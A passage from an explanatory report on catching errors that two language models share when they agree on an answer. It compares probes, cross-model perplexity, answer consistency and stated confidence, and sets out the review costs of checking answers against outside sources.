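Gemma's result on GSM8K is the most relevant to agreed answers because errors were rarest there. The probe's 48.7% would just pass the 45% threshold, and the verdict's 26.3% would not. But errors were ten times as common there as among the 1% models' agreed answers, and they included mistakes that a second model would have exposed. Errors that two models share could be harder for the probe to find.

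The probe also did worse when the researchers trained it on one test and used it on the other. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than when a probe was trained on the same test it was used on. The model's own verdict, which needs no training, beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and maximum reply length also differed between the tests, so the different problems may not be the only cause of the drop.

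An organisation would therefore need labelled answers from its own model on its own kind of item, and would have to retest the probe after changing either. Labelling 2,000 answers at $50 each would cost $100,000, almost three times the cost of settling the 180 disputes. That could make sense for a long series of similar lists but not for one. The organisation would also need access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

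### How surprised a second model is

Gorbett and Jana propose a signal that needs no labels. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and the signal, called cross-model perplexity, measures how unlikely it finds the answer's words. In their example, Llama answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen gives that year a low probability, which marks the answer as suspect. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is

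perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

where each p is the probability that the second model gives to the next token. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 1%, it is 100.

On MMLU, the average ranking score was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, at 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia questions without a reference text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

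Cross-model perplexity works well when only the first model is wrong. When Llama read OLMo's answers to MMLU questions, perplexity was on average 154 times as high in those cases as when both models were right. The measure works badly when the two models have the same gaps in their knowledge. On Mistral's trivia answers read by Qwen, which is almost equally accurate, it scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

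This limits perplexity's use on agreed items, because the second model has just given the same answer and will seldom assign it a low probability. Perplexity might still separate answers to which the second model assigned only slightly more probability than the alternatives from those to which it assigned much more. Its main advantage over comparing answers is that the second model doesn't have to write one, but the review rule already requires answers from both models. An organisation could instead have a third model read the agreed answers, but this, like collecting a third answer, exposes only the errors that the third model doesn't share.

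### Answers that a model repeats

Another common signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this signal using 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% interval, 40% to 56%).

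The repeated answers were hardly more reliable than the rest. Across all the GPQA results, gpt-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. An expert reviewing the less consistent 23% of results would have caught only about 29% of the errors, slightly more than by reviewing a random 23%. Consistency was a more useful signal for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its repeated answers were wrong 28% of the time with this reasoning and 39% without it.

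Misconceptions don't explain all of gpt-4.1's consistent errors. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, its most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of them, so some of its consistency came from the position of an option. A few answer keys also seem to be wrong. The 48% should not be applied to current reasoning models, which the main study didn't test, or to easier questions.

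Some of the errors recur in models from another developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 both failed 14 of the 46 questions that Ding compared, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14. Their general preferences for certain answer letters would have produced about five matches (38%).

These signals can do much better on easier questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a confidence score with each answer to 99 trivia questions. The scores ranked errors very well (0.96 and 0.94), and better than comparing each answer with three repetitions did (0.77 and 0.79). All three repetitions supported the original answer on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

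With so few errors, those scores are imprecise, and other models may give quite different results. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), the reported confidence of a small model that runs on users' devices averaged about 99% and was almost useless for finding errors (0.52 to 0.53). Repeated answers worked better for that model.

### Why a shared misconception looks confident

If a false claim is common in the texts on which both models trained, the first model gives the false answer a high probability. It therefore repeats the answer, reports high confidence in it and approves it when asked to judge it. The second model also gives the answer a high probability. All these signals measure how strongly a model favours an answer, so a common misconception can score as well as a fact.

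Errors are especially hard to find among agreed answers. When a model has low confidence in its answer, the other model is more likely to give a different one, and the item then goes to the expert. The remaining errors among agreed answers therefore tend to be ones in which both models have high confidence.

Training a probe on correct labels may not avoid this problem. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe can do well in training by detecting which answers the model endorses. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) trained a simple probe to recognise right answers in either mathematics or questions about films, then tested it on the other subject. Each test pair contained a wrong answer that the model endorsed and a right answer that it rejected. The probe scored the wrong answer higher in 57% to 87% of pairs,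 depending on the model and subject.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The Confidence Manifold*, where probes detected common misconceptions far better than signals taken from a model's output. A probe trained on one dataset was close to random on others, but training on several together brought the scores back up to between 0.73 and 0.91. Probes may therefore help with kinds of misconception that somebody has already labelled. Both studies used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so neither shows whether its results hold for leading models.

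Current models show the same pattern with words that a document redefines. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list. A model that sees one clause without this definition may give the word its usual, broader meaning. The paper uses multiple-choice questions built around invented company vocabularies to measure how often this happens. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 36.5% of questions about redefined common words and 4.2% of questions about words with their usual meaning.

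DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed on 78% of the questions that Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. The two models may have chosen different wrong options on some of these questions, and those errors would still cause disputes. On the redefined words, DeepSeek's own signals gave almost no warning of errors, with ranking scores of 0.56 for disagreement between ten repeated answers and 0.46 for stated confidence.

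### Checks that use outside evidence

A check can expose a shared misconception if its result depends on something other than what the models learned. Calculation is often the easiest such check. When all four of Liu's models gave a chemical energy per mole instead of per gram, a program that compared the units of the question and the answer would have detected the mismatch. An experiment can be as simple as running code to see whether it does what the models predicted, or as expensive as a laboratory measurement. Looking up a source works for questions about contracts, laws and drug labels.

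Wu and Xiao show how much the outside source matters. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash the same 761 synthetic questions with two kinds of definition. With the company's own definition, the model corrected 209 of its 229 errors but changed six right answers to wrong ones. With a definition it wrote from its general knowledge, it corrected 86 errors but made 79 right answers wrong. If an expert reviewed the answers that changed, almost all of those flagged using the company's definition would be real errors. About half of those flagged using DeepSeek's definition would be false alarms, leaving aside changes from one wrong option to another.

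Errors are harder to fix in real documents. In commercial contracts, supplying the source definition fixed only about half of the errors, and an automatic search for relevant passages returned the definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The contract results are less certain, because a model wrote the answer keys and two other models both supported only 13 of the 20 keys they checked.

Checking an answer by calculation can also fail if a model sets up the calculation. If one of Liu's models wrote a program based on the same mistaken assumption about the particle accelerator, the program would give the same wrong number of turns. The check is more useful if its formula comes from a textbook or an expert, or if it tests the answer in a different way.

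The spending rule also applies to these checks. Suppose looking up a source costs $0.50 per answer. Checking all 9,820 agreed answers of the 1% models then costs $4,910. The lookups contradict 98 answers, 30 of which are wrong, and an expert reviews all 98 at $50 each. The total is $9,810, or $327 per correction, compared with $900 for disputes and about $8,200 for random checks of agreed answers. If the lookups exposed only six errors and raised the same 68 false alarms, each correction would cost about $1,400. In that case the organisation should settle the disputes first, but the lookups would still correct far more errors per dollar than random checks.
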